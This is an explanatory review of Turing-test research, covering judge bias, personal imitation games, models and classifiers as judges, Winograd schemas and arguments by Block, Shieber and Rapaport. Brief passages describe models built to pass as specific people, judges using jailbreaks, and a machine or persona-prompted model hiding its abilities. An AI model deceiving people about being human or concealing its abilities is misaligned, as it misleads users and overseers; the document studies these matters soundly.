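These judges saw one replay at a time, so a habit of trusting or suspecting everyone could distort the score, as it could in a two-party game. Researchers can separate this bias from skill using signal detection theory, as Arsal and colleagues did in their study of blind and sighted people. In this theory, sensitivity (*d*′) measures how well a judge distinguishes the two kinds of respondent and is 0 for guessing. The criterion (*c*) measures how far the judge leans towards one answer.

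The judges in the BEAGLE test called 62 per cent of the real replays real, but also 57 per cent of the simulated ones. Their *d*′ was 0.15, and their criterion was −0.24, so they leaned towards "real". Wang and colleagues had set bounds of −0.3 and 0.3 for *d*′, at which an unbiased judge would be right about 44 and 56 per cent of the time. These bounds are stricter than those in the Finnish example. Wang and colleagues rejected both the hypothesis that *d*′ lay below the lower bound and the hypothesis that it lay above the upper one (*p* = 0.038 for the upper bound). They concluded that the simulations were equivalent to real students' work.

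The margin was narrow, with a 90 per cent interval for *d*′ of about 0.01 to 0.29, so the judges could probably tell the difference very slightly. The standard error matches what one gets by treating all 852 judgements as independent, although each person made about 12. If some people were consistently better than others, the true interval is wider and could easily extend beyond 0.3.

### The reasons behind the verdicts

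A ratio near zero can come from judges who have no useful clues, or from judges whose good and bad clues cancel out. Segersven and Henttonen sorted the Finnish rounds by the judges' reasons, which helps to tell which had happened. For example, they would count a round under language if the judge asked about a childhood memory but decided because of a spelling mistake.

| Main basis for the decision | Rounds | Correct minus incorrect | Ratio |
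|---|---|---|---|
| Selfhood: memories, feelings, tastes, routines | 73 | +10 | 0.14 |
| Language: slang, grammar, expressions | 58 | −20 | −0.35 |
| Technical: what language models can and can't do | 24 | +7 | 0.29 |
| Situation: access to the physical world | 14 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Sequence: consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −1 | −0.11 |

The third column adds up to −4, the same as 66 correct minus 70 incorrect. Language was the main reason the total was so low. In the other 120 rounds, correct judgments outnumbered incorrect ones by 16, which gives a ratio of 0.13.

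Half of the judges started with language, and 30 of the 36 relied on it at least once. The most common clue was colloquial Finnish, which 16 judges mentioned across 23 rounds, always as a sign of a human. They were right only twice, wrong 15 times and undecided six times, for a ratio of −0.57.

In one of these rounds, the judge asked what advice the respondents would give their ten-year-old selves. One respondent said to worry less about what others think and to do what you like, even if it's a bit embarrassing. The other said to start exercising earlier and to buy Bitcoin on turning 18. The judge chose the first respondent because of a missing comma and a colloquial verb form. Segersven and Henttonen use the exchange to illustrate how judges went by form and ignored content, since the second answer was more specific.

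Technical reasons had the highest ratio, but the evidence for them is weak. In the paper's table, they are listed as leading to significantly more correct than incorrect verdicts. The text gives *p* = .059 and calls this a trend, which is the better description because .059 is above the usual threshold of .05. If the judges had been wrong in three of the rounds they got right, the ratio would have dropped from 0.29 to 0.04.

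The tests also appear to compare each kind of reason with all the other rounds rather than with chance. Selfhood did significantly better than the other rounds (*p* = .043), but those included the 58 language rounds, which scored so low that almost any other reason would look good beside them. Its ratio of 0.14 over 73 rounds is not clearly better than guessing. Only the language result is solid, because language did much worse than the other reasons (*p* < .001) and its ratio of −0.35 over 58 rounds is also well below chance. Segersven and Henttonen got a similar pattern from a model that allowed for several rounds coming from the same judge.

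The judges' confidence was a poor guide to which reasons worked. Judges who had relied on selfhood at least once were less confident in their final verdicts, even though reasons based on selfhood worked better than those based on language.

Judges also chose their own questions, so a reason may look successful because good judges favoured it. Arsal and colleagues point out that some judges ask harder and more revealing questions than others. To find out whether technical questions help, researchers would have to tell some randomly chosen judges to ask them.

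### A weakness of the model or of the judge

Researchers can check the reasons a judge gives. If a judge writes that real people use slang and machines don't, researchers can count the slang in all the answers from both. The count shows whether the people and machines differed, and comparing it with the verdict shows whether the judge interpreted the difference correctly.

If the difference is real and the judge was right, the judge's reason probably points to a specific weakness in the imitation that developers can try to fix. The BEAGLE judges noticed several. Some simulated students loaded Python's mathematics library before their code needed it, while real students loaded it when they first used it. Loading it early suggests that the system already had the finished solution, which a beginner wouldn't. Some simulated students also wrote descriptions several lines long for their functions,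 which real students seldom do in a timed exercise.

If a judge cites a difference that doesn't exist, the reason shows a weakness in the judge, not the model. In BEAGLE, real and simulated students commented their code in much the same way, yet several judges took comments as a sign of AI. Another judge was sure that students follow a clear line of thought while an AI works in no particular order, and was right only a third of the time. Wang and colleagues found that graduate students and professionals did no better than beginners.

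The difference in colloquial Finnish seems to have been real, but the judges misread it. In most of the 23 rounds, the model sounded more colloquial than the human. Judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human in 17 rounds and were wrong in 15 of them. They had an outdated idea of what models can write, but the model may also have had a weakness, because it followed a prompt to write casually and was more casual than people are when they answer questions for a university study. Counting the colloquial forms in all 178 pairs of answers would show whether the model was more colloquial in general or only in the rounds where a judge mentioned it.

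This overdone casualness isn't evidence of poor Finnish, and a small change to the prompt might remove it. A failure to describe fear on a climbing route, as in the game with rock climbers, would be harder to fix by changing the prompt. Researchers can distinguish these two kinds of failure by repeating the game with a different prompt and new judges.

### How reliable the sorting is

The two researchers developed their categories from the data. They started with four, tried them on 20 rounds, and added the fifth after disagreeing about some of those rounds. Then each sorted all 178 rounds. They chose the same category for 109 and disagreed on 69, or 39 per cent.

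Some of this agreement would occur even if they had sorted at random, because two people who both use "selfhood" a lot will often coincide. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The observed agreement was 0.61, and the published kappa of 0.46 implies that about 0.28 was expected by chance: (0.61 − 0.28) / (1 − 0.28) = 0.46. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Segersven and Henttonen call 0.46 moderate. They settled the 69 disagreements by discussion and chose one researcher's answer in 28 cases and the other's in 41.

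The disagreements are understandable. In Segersven and Mannila's game between programmers, for example, the judge remarked that one answer read like a list. That remark is about language, but it also draws on knowledge of how models write, so it could count as technical.

In the Finnish results, this matters most where the margins are small. The technical rounds were seven verdicts ahead, so recategorizing a few could remove much of that lead. The language rounds were 20 behind, so the same change would affect them less. The finding about colloquial Finnish hardly depends on the categories, because it is based on judges who used the word.

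Even perfect sorting would only classify the reasons judges wrote down. A judge may choose a respondent on instinct and then look for a respectable reason, and a single main category leaves out whatever else affected the decision. Researchers could allow several categories per round and hide from the sorters whether the judge was right. If sorters know the result, one who expects technical knowledge to help might file a doubtful reason under "technical" when the verdict was correct and under "language" when it was wrong.

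## Variants that change the target, the judge or the questions

The Finnish judges had never met the people they questioned, so they could only judge whether an answer sounded human. Someone who knows the respondent can also judge whether it sounds like that person. Some researchers have therefore had the model imitate a specific person for judges who know that person. Others have kept the target and changed the judge, or replaced the conversation with fixed questions.

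### Imitating one person in front of friends

Wellyanto and colleagues devised the Personal Imitation Game, in which a judge chats with two players. One is a friend of the judge and writes as usual. The other also knows that friend and impersonates them. After ten minutes at most, the judge has to pick out the real friend. The players discuss a set topic, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper. Personal questions unrelated to the topic are against the rules, because a judge could otherwise identify the friend by asking, for example, what the judge gave them for their last birthday.

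Thirty students, in ten groups of three who knew each other well, first played the game without a machine. Judges found the real friend in 17 of 30 rounds (57 per cent), which is not distinguishable from guessing. Judges who chose wrongly were 72 per cent sure on average, compared with 86 per cent for those who chose correctly.

Wellyanto and colleagues then built a system to imitate their lead author. It used Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, with a prompt that contained his personality test, a description of his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. Before each reply, the system searched an archive of 434,085 messages from his conversations and added the 50 most relevant excerpts to the prompt. Twenty of his friends played without knowing that an AI was involved.

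In ten rounds the author was absent, and the system and a human friend both claimed to be him. Judges chose the system in seven of them. In another 20 rounds the system played against the author, and judges identified the author in 13.

Neither result differs significantly from chance. If judges had chosen by tossing a coin, a split at least as uneven as 7 to 3 would occur in 34 per cent of such experiments, and one at least as uneven as 13 to 7 in 26 per cent. The results would have reached the usual threshold for significance if judges had chosen the system in at least nine of the ten rounds and the author in at least 15 of the 20. So the experiment doesn't establish that the system imitates the author better than his friends do, or that the author is more convincing than the system.

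Unlike most Turing tests, the game provides a human score in the imitator's role. The system fooled judges in 35 per cent of its rounds against the real person, and the students fooled each other in 43 per cent of theirs. This is close to the comparison Turing asked for, but there were too few rounds to tell the two rates apart. The two sets of rounds also had different judges and imitated different people, and the author had to answer two chats at once, which may have made him less like himself.

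His friends' comments are more informative than their votes. The system exaggerated his habits, using too many emojis and starting three messages with "Yo bruh" in the same format. One friend noticed that it wrote "let's gooooo" early in the conversation, when the author usually saves it for the end. Another called the respondent incompetent and got no reaction, though the author would have pushed back. A stranger would have had no reason to find any of this odd, except perhaps the repetition.

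The prompt may have caused some of these faults, since its instruction to stay on topic discourages arguing. The system repeated itself despite an instruction not to repeat messages, so the repetition is better evidence of a weakness in the model.

### Friends and strangers

An imitation that convinces strangers can fail to convince the imitated person's friends. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) worked with a volunteer who had contributed about ten years of private messages. The volunteer and five systems based on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered the same 60 questions, half about everyday matters and half about opinions. Judges ranked the six answers by how likely each was to be the volunteer's own. Seven judges had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years, and the other five were strangers who had read a basic profile.

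The researchers fine-tuned some of the systems, training the model further on the volunteer's messages. Other systems used the model unchanged and looked up relevant messages or memories before each answer. Two systems combined fine-tuning with lookup.

Strangers preferred the answers of one look-up system to the volunteer's own, by a margin much too large for chance. Friends most often ranked the volunteer's own answers first and found the systems that only looked things up the least convincing. One question was whether the volunteer preferred big cities or small ones, and the volunteer chose big cities and gave a short reason. The look-up system's answer also leaned towards big cities, but mentioned sometimes wanting the quiet of a small town. The answer was reasonable, but the judges ranked it last of the five machine answers.

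Fine-tuning helped most with the volunteer's brief, casual chat style, while looking up old messages helped more with opinions. Systems that did both did best with friends. This variant can show whether a model has failed to learn how someone talks or what that person thinks. Strangers can hardly judge either. With one volunteer and twelve judges, this is a case study. The very small *p*-values come from each judge ranking many answers, and they are little evidence of how other people's friends would do.

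*IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) covered more people. Models imitated 12 individuals, and 114 judges who knew them to some degree took part in three-minute, two-party chats. The table shows how often judges believed they were talking to the real person.

| Respondent | Accepted as the real person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with sample messages and a memory | 5% |
| o1, with sample messages and a memory | 13% |
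| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with sample messages and a memory | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on 500 examples, with a memory | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on the full history, with a memory | 44% |
| The real person | 71% |

The small Llama model did better than the much more capable ones because it had been fine-tuned on a person's actual messages. The others had only a sample conversation to copy, and they wrote in a polished, overenthusiastic tone. But the fine-tuned models sometimes changed the subject abruptly. Shi and colleagues suspect that they picked this up from real messages, which often refer to events outside the chat.

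Judges also mistook the real person for an AI in 29 per cent of chats. Even siblings and close friends had trouble if they seldom texted each other, presumably because they didn't know how the person texted.

Judges reliably caught the models by asking about current events or where the respondent was at that moment. Jailbreaks mostly failed, although they had been among the most accurate approaches in Jones and Bergen's games. Shi and colleagues say this is because their judges tended to use old, well-known tricks. A model connected to the web could have answered some of the questions about current events, so the models failed these questions partly because they lacked web access.

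### Judges who only read

In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), Rathi, Taylor and colleagues had new judges read 500 transcripts from Jones and Bergen's 2023 games rather than hold conversations themselves. The judges were 109 students in what the paper called a displaced test, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in an inverted test.

The students were right 48.6 per cent of the time and the original judges 64.8 per cent, but the gap was smaller in the later study, which used a single population. The students judged the best GPT-4 imitator to be human in 78 per cent of its transcripts, but judged real people to be human in only 58 per cent of theirs. A displaced test can therefore identify machine text that would pass as human in a public discussion.

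Students did worse on longer transcripts, although these contain more evidence. The original judges could stop whenever they liked, and they probably stopped early if they had spotted the machine. If so, many of the short transcripts would end just after an answer that revealed the respondent was a machine.

GPT-4 judged only 36.4 per cent of the transcripts correctly, which is worse than guessing. It always recognised the old chatbot ELIZA as a machine, but it called real people human in 35 per cent of cases and the best GPT-4 imitator human in 71 per cent. Its accuracy rose to 58 per cent when it read 50 transcripts in a row and could see its earlier verdicts, but 29 correct out of 50 could easily be luck.

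Rathi and colleagues also tried a statistical method that compares the probability of a message with that of slightly altered versions. Altering machine text tends to lower its probability more than altering human text does, because a model has already chosen likely words. The method was right 69 per cent of the time, more often than the live judges. However, the researchers chose the cut-off between human and machine using the same 500 transcripts it was tested on, so the method would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

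### Language models as judges

GPT-4 couldn't ask the respondents anything, which might explain its poor results. But the models in the Paris experiment, *When machines judge humanness* (2025), could ask up to ten questions of their own, and they still almost never identified another model as AI. On average they gave the AI respondents an 88 per cent chance of being human, and real people 78 per cent.

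This may be partly because they asked most often about emotions, memory and behaviour, and such questions had also done little to expose the models in Jones and Bergen's games. They usually justified their verdicts by how authentic the respondent's personality or feelings seemed.

GPT-5 did much better in a 2026 experiment by Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues. *Beyond pass or fail* collected answers to questions about short stories in which a character lies, jokes or misunderstands something. It paired a correct human answer with a correct model answer and asked judges to find either the human one or the machine one. More than 3,800 people judged one pair each. GPT-4 and GPT-5 each judged pairs that included their own answers.

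The table gives each judge's sensitivity, *d*′, which is 0 for guessing. A judge who was never wrong would score about 2.56, given the few verdicts per pair and the correction that Zhao and colleagues applied.

| Judge | Machine answers from | Asked to find the machine's answer | Asked to find the human's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 |
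| People | GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

GPT-4's negative score means it was wrong much more often than chance would explain. Its own answers were longer than people's, and when it had to find the human answer, it tended to pick the long one.

Zhao and colleagues also used a simple statistical model to distinguish human answers from machine ones. Using 12 features of the text, such as length, typing errors and punctuation, it told human answers from GPT-4's with 98 per cent accuracy and from GPT-5's with 93 per cent. People therefore had trouble with GPT-5 mostly because they failed to use clues that were present. They still paid attention to length, although GPT-5's answers were not longer than human ones, and they made little use of its denser punctuation and lack of typing errors. When looking for the machine's answer, people who often used chatbots relied on the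 right clues more than others did.

If judges in an ordinary Turing test perform at chance, but a second judge or a statistical model can tell the machine from the human using the same text, the original judges overlooked something. If the second judge or model also fails, there may still be a difference that none of them could detect.

GPT-5's success doesn't mean that the models in Paris would have succeeded with better questions. GPT-5 always saw a human answer beside the machine's, so it couldn't call both human. The machine answers were all its own, and it wrote them without being told to seem human. A persona prompt that asks for typing errors would weaken one of the main clues GPT-5 relied on.

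GPT-5's explanations were less reliable than its verdicts. It wrote that detail, readability and an analytical tone pointed to a machine, but when judging, it treated all three as signs of a human. People described their own use of clues more accurately. A developer who relied on GPT-5's explanations to make a model seem more human might therefore change the wrong things, even though the verdicts were correct.

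### Classifiers

Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues (2022), in *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, compared simple classifiers with human judges in 25,650 small tests of language and vision. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new items into groups. Judges saw one answer at a time and said whether it came from a human or a machine. Each figure below is the average of two rates, how often judges recognised human answers and how often they recognised machine ones.

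| Task | People | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Captions for pictures | 57% | 78% |
| Conversations | 57% | 66% |
| Naming objects in a picture | 58% | 81% |
| Eye movements over a picture | 57% | 80% |

The classifier also did better than people on word associations, but worse when the task was to name a picture's main colour. In the conversation task, it saw only single sentences, while people read the whole exchange.

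The comparison favours the classifiers because they had trained on labelled answers and the people had not. When Zhang and colleagues tested the classifiers on models absent from their training data, the classifiers still beat people on captions and word associations but did slightly worse than people on conversations. A classifier partly learns patterns specific to particular models, so it needs updating as new models appear, as human experts do.

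The caption classifier had no access to the pictures, so it could not check whether a caption was accurate. It still recognised machine captions much better than people who could see the pictures. This shows that the machines wrote differently from people, but not that they misunderstood the pictures.

Researchers can identify those differences by giving a classifier interpretable features. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine openly available models reply to social media posts in the style of particular users. A classifier that read the text itself could tell the models' replies from human ones with at least 85 per cent accuracy. Its accuracy was still 70 to 80 per cent after the researchers had tried several ways of making the replies more human.

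They then trained a second classifier on measurements such as word length, emojis and toxicity, and compared how often people and models wrote about various subjects and emotions. Toxicity was an important clue on X, Bluesky and Reddit. Hashtags and emojis mattered on X, and the models also differed from people in how they expressed affection and optimism. Models given extra training to follow instructions were easier to detect than versions without it.

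Some of the models that were hardest for the first classifier to detect differed from people on the most subjects and emotions, so evading a detector is a poor measure of how closely a model matches human writing. Pagan and colleagues also found that choosing replies for being hard to detect made them less similar in meaning to what the user had actually written.

This method can detect small differences that appear only across thousands of replies, such as slightly too much optimism. A judge in a single conversation would be unlikely to notice them. The method can't show whether these differences matter to anyone. Most of the models were small, and all are now old.

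### Fixed questions

In *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed replacing the conversation with questions that have one right answer. Chatbots of the time got through conversations by joking and changing the subject, which doesn't work on such questions. In the best-known example, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it is too big, and the machine must say what "it" refers to. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. Grammar doesn't settle the answer, because "it" could refer to either noun, but people answer easily because they know how objects and containers work.

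As with the pairs of car-wash questions, a program gains nothing by always preferring the same kind of answer. Fixed questions also remove the effect of a judge's skill and let researchers compare programs from different years.

In a 2016 contest, the best program answered 58 per cent of the questions correctly, and the prize required 90 per cent. Three years later, Sakaguchi and colleagues wrote about 44,000 similar questions, called WinoGrande, and trained a language model on them that then got 90 per cent on the original challenge. On the new questions, which the researchers had filtered to remove accidental clues, models got at most 79 per cent and people got 94. So the score on the original questions probably overstated what the models understood. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, which Davis and Morgenstern later helped to write, accepts that programs had beaten the test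 but not that they had acquired common sense.

### When the judge cannot follow up

A judge who hears that the trophy is too big could ask whether a larger suitcase would help, or what would happen if the suitcase were soft. Someone who understood the situation could answer easily, while a program that had learned which noun usually goes with "big" might contradict itself. A fixed test that stops at the first answer marks both correct. It can include follow-up questions, but these can't cover every odd answer a model might give.

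It is less certain how much follow-up questions improve a judge's verdict. Zhang and colleagues found that people who read finished conversations were right 57 per cent of the time, while judges who questioned GPT-3.5 Turbo and a person through a phone app were right every time. But the live judges could also compare two respondents, some of the model's replies revealed that it was an AI, and the timing and length of its replies may have helped judges identify it. Some of the games allowed only one question, so those judges succeeded without follow-up questions. Choosing the question may have helped them more than being able to ask another.

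Follow-up questions are more clearly useful for finding out what is wrong with a model. One example is the system whose answer favored big cities but mentioned sometimes wanting the quiet of a small town. A friend who could reply might ask where it would move tomorrow if it had to choose. A big city, backed by the volunteer's usual reasons, would mean the system had the right opinion but had expressed it too cautiously, while the small town would mean it had the opinion wrong. The judges who ranked its written answer last couldn't tell which fault it had.

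## What passing or failing establishes

A Turing test result doesn't establish whether a model can think, and neither does a silly answer to an easy question. Some people still conclude that a model can think when it passes, and others that it can't when it fails or gives such an answer. Philosophers were arguing about these conclusions decades before language models could hold a conversation.

### A machine that looks up its replies

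In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that a machine could pass the Turing test and have no intelligence at all. By intelligence he meant thought or reason, which dull people have as well as clever ones.

Block thought people were too easily fooled to serve as judges. He gave the example of ELIZA, whose inventor had a secretary who asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program privately. Block therefore proposed a stricter standard with no human judge, so that the result wouldn't depend on anyone's gullibility or on which questions a judge asks. To meet it, a machine must be able to reply sensibly to anything that anyone might type, which is more than any actual Turing test can check.

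Block then imagined a machine that would meet even this standard in conversations of up to an hour. It stores every possible conversation of that length, with a sensible reply at every point. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, calls it the Aunt Bertha machine, because its replies could be those that Block's fictional Aunt Bertha would have given. Each time the judge types something, the machine does nothing but look up the whole conversation so far and send the next stored reply.

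Block thought a machine that looked up its replies in a complete dictionary of responses would have "the intelligence of a toaster". Any thought behind the replies would be that of Aunt Bertha, the person the machine imitated in his example. Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, traces the idea to 1956, when Claude Shannon and John McCarthy sketched such a machine.

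Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what happens inside the system, though this need not match what happens inside people. He argued that if we met Martians who wrote for our journals and enjoyed our films, it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent just because their minds worked differently. His argument therefore doesn't support dismissing language models merely because they are unlike brains.

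### Why nobody could build it

Shieber accepts that Block's machine is logically possible, so a pass can't prove intelligence with certainty. But he argues that the machine could not physically exist, and that a few short tests would expose any real machine that worked the same way.

A judge can try only a few of all the possible conversations. Shieber compares this to throwing darts at random at a black board with a red patch on it. If 75 out of 100 darts hit the patch, it almost certainly covers more than half the board. Now suppose a machine can reply sensibly in no more than half of all possible conversations, and a judge picks *k* of them at random. The chance that the machine does well in over three-quarters of them is less than

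e<sup>−*k*/16</sup>

For 100 conversations this is about 1 in 500, and for 1,000 it is about 1 in 10<sup>27</sup>. (For 300, Shieber gives 1 in 10 billion, but his formula gives about 1 in 140 million.) Shieber borrows the idea from interactive proofs in computer science, in which someone asks random questions until the chance of error is as small as they like.

The rest of Shieber's argument concerns storage. English carries about one bit of information per character, so each extra character roughly doubles the number of possible conversations. There are about a thousand possible conversations of ten characters and about a million of twenty. A machine that looks up its replies needs storage that grows just as fast. Physicists estimate that the universe can hold about 10<sup>120</sup> bits, which Shieber raises to 10<sup>200</sup> to be safe. A store of that size could cover conversations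 of only about 670 characters, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to say aloud. With 10<sup>1200</sup> bits, it could cover about 800 words.

A machine that keeps passing sufficiently long Turing tests can't be looking up whole conversations. Shieber claims only this, and he allows that another argument against the test might succeed.

He also explains why people disagree so strongly about such arguments. Some think intelligence is like a bad cold, which has a hidden cause, so a boy can fake the symptoms to get out of school. Others think it is like fluency in Italian, because anyone who can speak perfect Italian for an hour is fluent. Shieber's calculation rules out one kind of faking, but it doesn't settle which comparison is right.

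### Whether the answer covers language models

A language model is much too small to be Block's machine, even though it learns from an enormous amount of text. LLaMa-3.1-405B, which passed Jones and Bergen's test with a persona, has 405 billion parameters, or about 6.5 trillion bits at 16 bits each. By Shieber's method, a store of that size could only cover conversations of up to about 43 characters, or nine words. Even a short game is longer than that, so the model can't have a stored reply for every conversation a judge might start.

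Shieber's assumption that the judge samples evenly from all possible conversations is harder to apply, because real judges don't sample that way. In most of Jones and Bergen's games, the judges made small talk, which is common in a model's training data, so they learned little about how the models handle other kinds of conversation.

Suppose a model replies sensibly to 95 per cent of small talk but only 40 per cent of everything else. A judge whose questions are nine-tenths small talk will get sensible replies about 90 per cent of the time, while a judge whose questions are one-tenth small talk will get them about 46 per cent of the time. Shieber's standard for a general ability to converse is sensible replies in half of all conversations, so the first judge would credit the model with that ability and the second would not.

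Training on vast amounts of text weakens Shieber's answer when judges ask familiar questions, because a model can pass by doing well in the conversations people usually have, without storing every conversation. In the riddle study, models solved riddles they had memorised but missed the plain answer once the trick was removed. But the best model did about as well as people on Li and colleagues' newly written pairs of everyday questions, which is hard to explain by recall alone. Passing a game full of questions like those would be much closer to the evidence Shieber had in mind.

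Shieber points out that this kind of proof also convinces only the person who asks the questions. Someone who reads the transcript can't rule out that the judge deliberately kept to topics the program handles well, which researchers call a "cooked demo". Jones and Bergen published all their transcripts, so readers can at least see what the judges asked.

A respondent can also pass by using someone else's ability. Block imagined a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other, so he seems brilliant even though none of the moves are his own. In a Turing test, a program could relay the judge's questions to a person, and a human respondent could now relay them to a chatbot. Jones and Bergen's software made relaying harder by preventing players from pasting text.

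### Rapaport on whether models have passed

In his January 2026 review, Rapaport answers both yes and no to the question of whether language models have passed the Turing test. He says there is no single Turing test, only many games that follow Turing's rules more or less closely. He would rather ask whether a system has consistently passed many of them with many judges. He calls judges "credulous" if they chat casually and take the replies as human, and "incredulous" if they are experts who probe for missing features of intelligence. In his view, language models have passed with the credulous public, but incredulous judges have not generally accepted them as intelligent.

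He supports the claim about incredulous judges with a list of 18 features that intelligence might require, though he doesn't insist on all of them. He thinks models can follow a whole conversation, but that they don't care about truth, can't model what the other person believes, and never act without being prompted. He admits that models change almost daily and that some items may already be wrong. The item about planning is now outdated, because systems built on language models can plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision.

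Several items also conflict with Rapaport's own account of judging. He says a judge responds only to what a system writes, and that how the system produces it is irrelevant to the verdict. Yet he discounts models' apparent ability to revise their beliefs because they lack a special module for this, and a judge could never discover that from the replies. If a model revised its answers sensibly whenever a judge gave it good reason to, even an incredulous judge would have to count that in its favour.

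Rapaport is more convincing about a limit on follow-up questions. Turing's examiner asked a machine why it had chosen a phrase in its sonnet, and the computer scientist Lance Fortnow similarly asked ChatGPT why it had used female pronouns in a translation. It explained that Vera is a female name. Rapaport asked Fortnow how he knew this was the real reason and not just more plausible text. People also invent reasons for what they have done. A good explanation shows that a model can defend its answer, but it doesn't show how the model reached it.

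Others think passing proves very little. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of language models, titled an April 2025 essay "AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test; here's why that hardly matters". Rapaport agrees that a pass doesn't settle whether a machine is intelligent, partly because the verdict depends so much on the judge. He compares it to a cooking contest in which a chef loses because one of the judges hates blue cheese.

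Rapaport thinks the practical question is how people treat what models write. When he searched for the actor David Alan Grier, Google's AI summary described Grier as an actor, a comedian and a professor of science and technology policy. It had combined two men with the same name. Rapaport says that people who accept such summaries are acting as judges in a Turing test without knowing it. That stretches the idea too far, because people can trust a summary while knowing that a machine wrote it. The danger he describes is real, but it comes from believing a false statement, which would be just as false if a person had written it.

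### Standing in for a person

Jones and Bergen draw a narrower conclusion from a pass. They think the test measures how humanlike a system seems and, at its core, substitutability, or whether the system can take a person's place without the other party noticing. Measuring substitutability doesn't require a theory of thought. It also matters in practice because such a system could take over the parts of jobs that consist of short conversations, or deceive a great many people.

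Their games support this conclusion well, because even judges trying to find the machine often mistook it for the person. But the models took the place of a stranger chatting for a few minutes, and they were instructed to play a persona that didn't claim wide knowledge of the world. If a company used the same model and prompt to answer customers' tax questions, the customers might well believe they were talking to a person, but they wouldn't get much help. Someone would have to check the model's advice to find out whether it could replace a tax adviser.

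Jones and Bergen also consider whether the models won through superficial tricks of grammar and vocabulary. They reply that a model has to seem more human than a real person to win a game, so tricks alone can't explain success, though they might explain failure. This is partly right, since ELIZA would not have beaten most of the human respondents just by using slang. But GPT-4.5 lost most of its games without the persona, so the style was necessary even if it wasn't enough.

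For Segersven and Henttonen, a pass shows that a system can display "credible membership in a particular social world". They reject the Turing test as a universal measure of machine intelligence, because a model that passes in one group may fail in another. In their account, the result depends on at least four things:

- how well the model knows the group's ways
- the prompt
- how many signs of membership the human participants share, and of what kind
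- how well the judges understand what AI can do

Segersven and Henttonen also think that people who dismiss a pass as surface mimicry underestimate how much competence it takes to talk fluently as a member. This argument is less convincing for a model, which can learn from what the group writes. The group in their test was also very broad, so the pass is little evidence of whether the model could talk like a Finnish nurse to other nurses.

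### Failing because of a difference

Turing offered his test as a sufficient condition for intelligence, so a machine could fail it and still be intelligent. Shieber considers the case against treating the test as a necessary condition so clear that he doesn't repeat it, and he singles out the cognitive scientist Robert French for making that case especially well.

French argued in 1990 that small, unconscious associations would reveal a machine. A judge could ask respondents to rate "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear and as the surname of a glamorous film star. Most English speakers feel that it suits the bear much better, although nobody has taught them this. The judge could put many such questions to ordinary people beforehand, then see which respondent's ratings were closest to theirs. French thought that only something that had experienced the world as people do could match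 their pattern of answers.

French compared the Turing test to a test for flight on an island where seagulls are the only flying things anyone has seen. The islanders decide that something can fly if they can't distinguish it from a seagull. Anything that passes can fly, but a bat or a helicopter would fail. He argued that the Turing test likewise detects human intelligence and would miss other kinds.

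Language models make French's prediction less certain. People's associations leave traces in what they write, so a model trained on enough text might learn that "Flugly" sounds more like a bear than a film star. In Jones and Bergen's games, questions about human experience did little to expose the models. But the judges didn't use long sets of rating questions that they had already tried on people, so the games don't show whether French's method would work. His point about failure still holds even if models can now pass his test.

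Block similarly wrote that a good judge might recognise an intelligent machine by its "machinish" style. When Rathi and colleagues sorted judges' reasons for calling a respondent an AI, they included perfect grammar, formality and excessive politeness, none of which would suggest stupidity in a person. Knowledge can also count against a machine. One of Jones and Bergen's judges explained a verdict by writing, "They didn't know something that any AI should know," so a model that had answered correctly might have been identified as an AI.

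Real people fail for equally poor reasons. In an example from Rathi and colleagues, a judge was completely certain that a human respondent was an AI, partly because the respondent mentioned taking crisps and guacamole to a Thanksgiving meal with friends, which is at most an unusual choice of food.

A respondent may also hide an ability. Block mentions an intelligent machine whose programmers have made it believe that acting intelligently is not in its interest. He therefore distinguished the capacity to act intelligently from the disposition to do so. A persona prompt that tells a model to be bad at maths can make it hide its ability in much the same way. A failed game may only show that the respondent lacks the disposition.

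Some failures reveal a lack of ability, and one way to recognise them is to ask whether an intelligent outsider would make the same mistake. A visitor from abroad wouldn't know where students in San Diego eat lunch and might write English too formally, but would know that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed there. A model that still misses this after a judge has reworded the question probably has a weakness in reasoning about everyday situations.

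### From one wrong answer to a general limit

In January 2024, one of Rapaport's correspondents asked ChatGPT for anagrams of "threads". It produced "struther", which isn't a word, has eight letters instead of seven, and contains neither an *a* nor a *d*. When he pointed out that "threads" has no *u*, it responded with an apology and "struther" again.

This one exchange refutes the claim that ChatGPT never fails at anagrams, but it gives little evidence of how often ChatGPT fails. Even if the correspondent had picked the word at random, one failure in one attempt would only rule out failure rates below 5 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Ten failures in ten attempts would rule out rates below 74 per cent. By the same arithmetic, a model that gives 100 right answers in a row might still fail up to about 3 per cent of the time.

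The cause isn't clear from the exchange either. Language models process text in pieces often longer than a letter, which makes spelling puzzles awkward for them, so the problem may have been with letters more than with reasoning. The correspondent remarked that the same system could write a six-page paper on the Russian Revolution that was hard to distinguish from a person's. Someone could test whether letters were the problem by typing the word with spaces between them and checking whether the answers improved.

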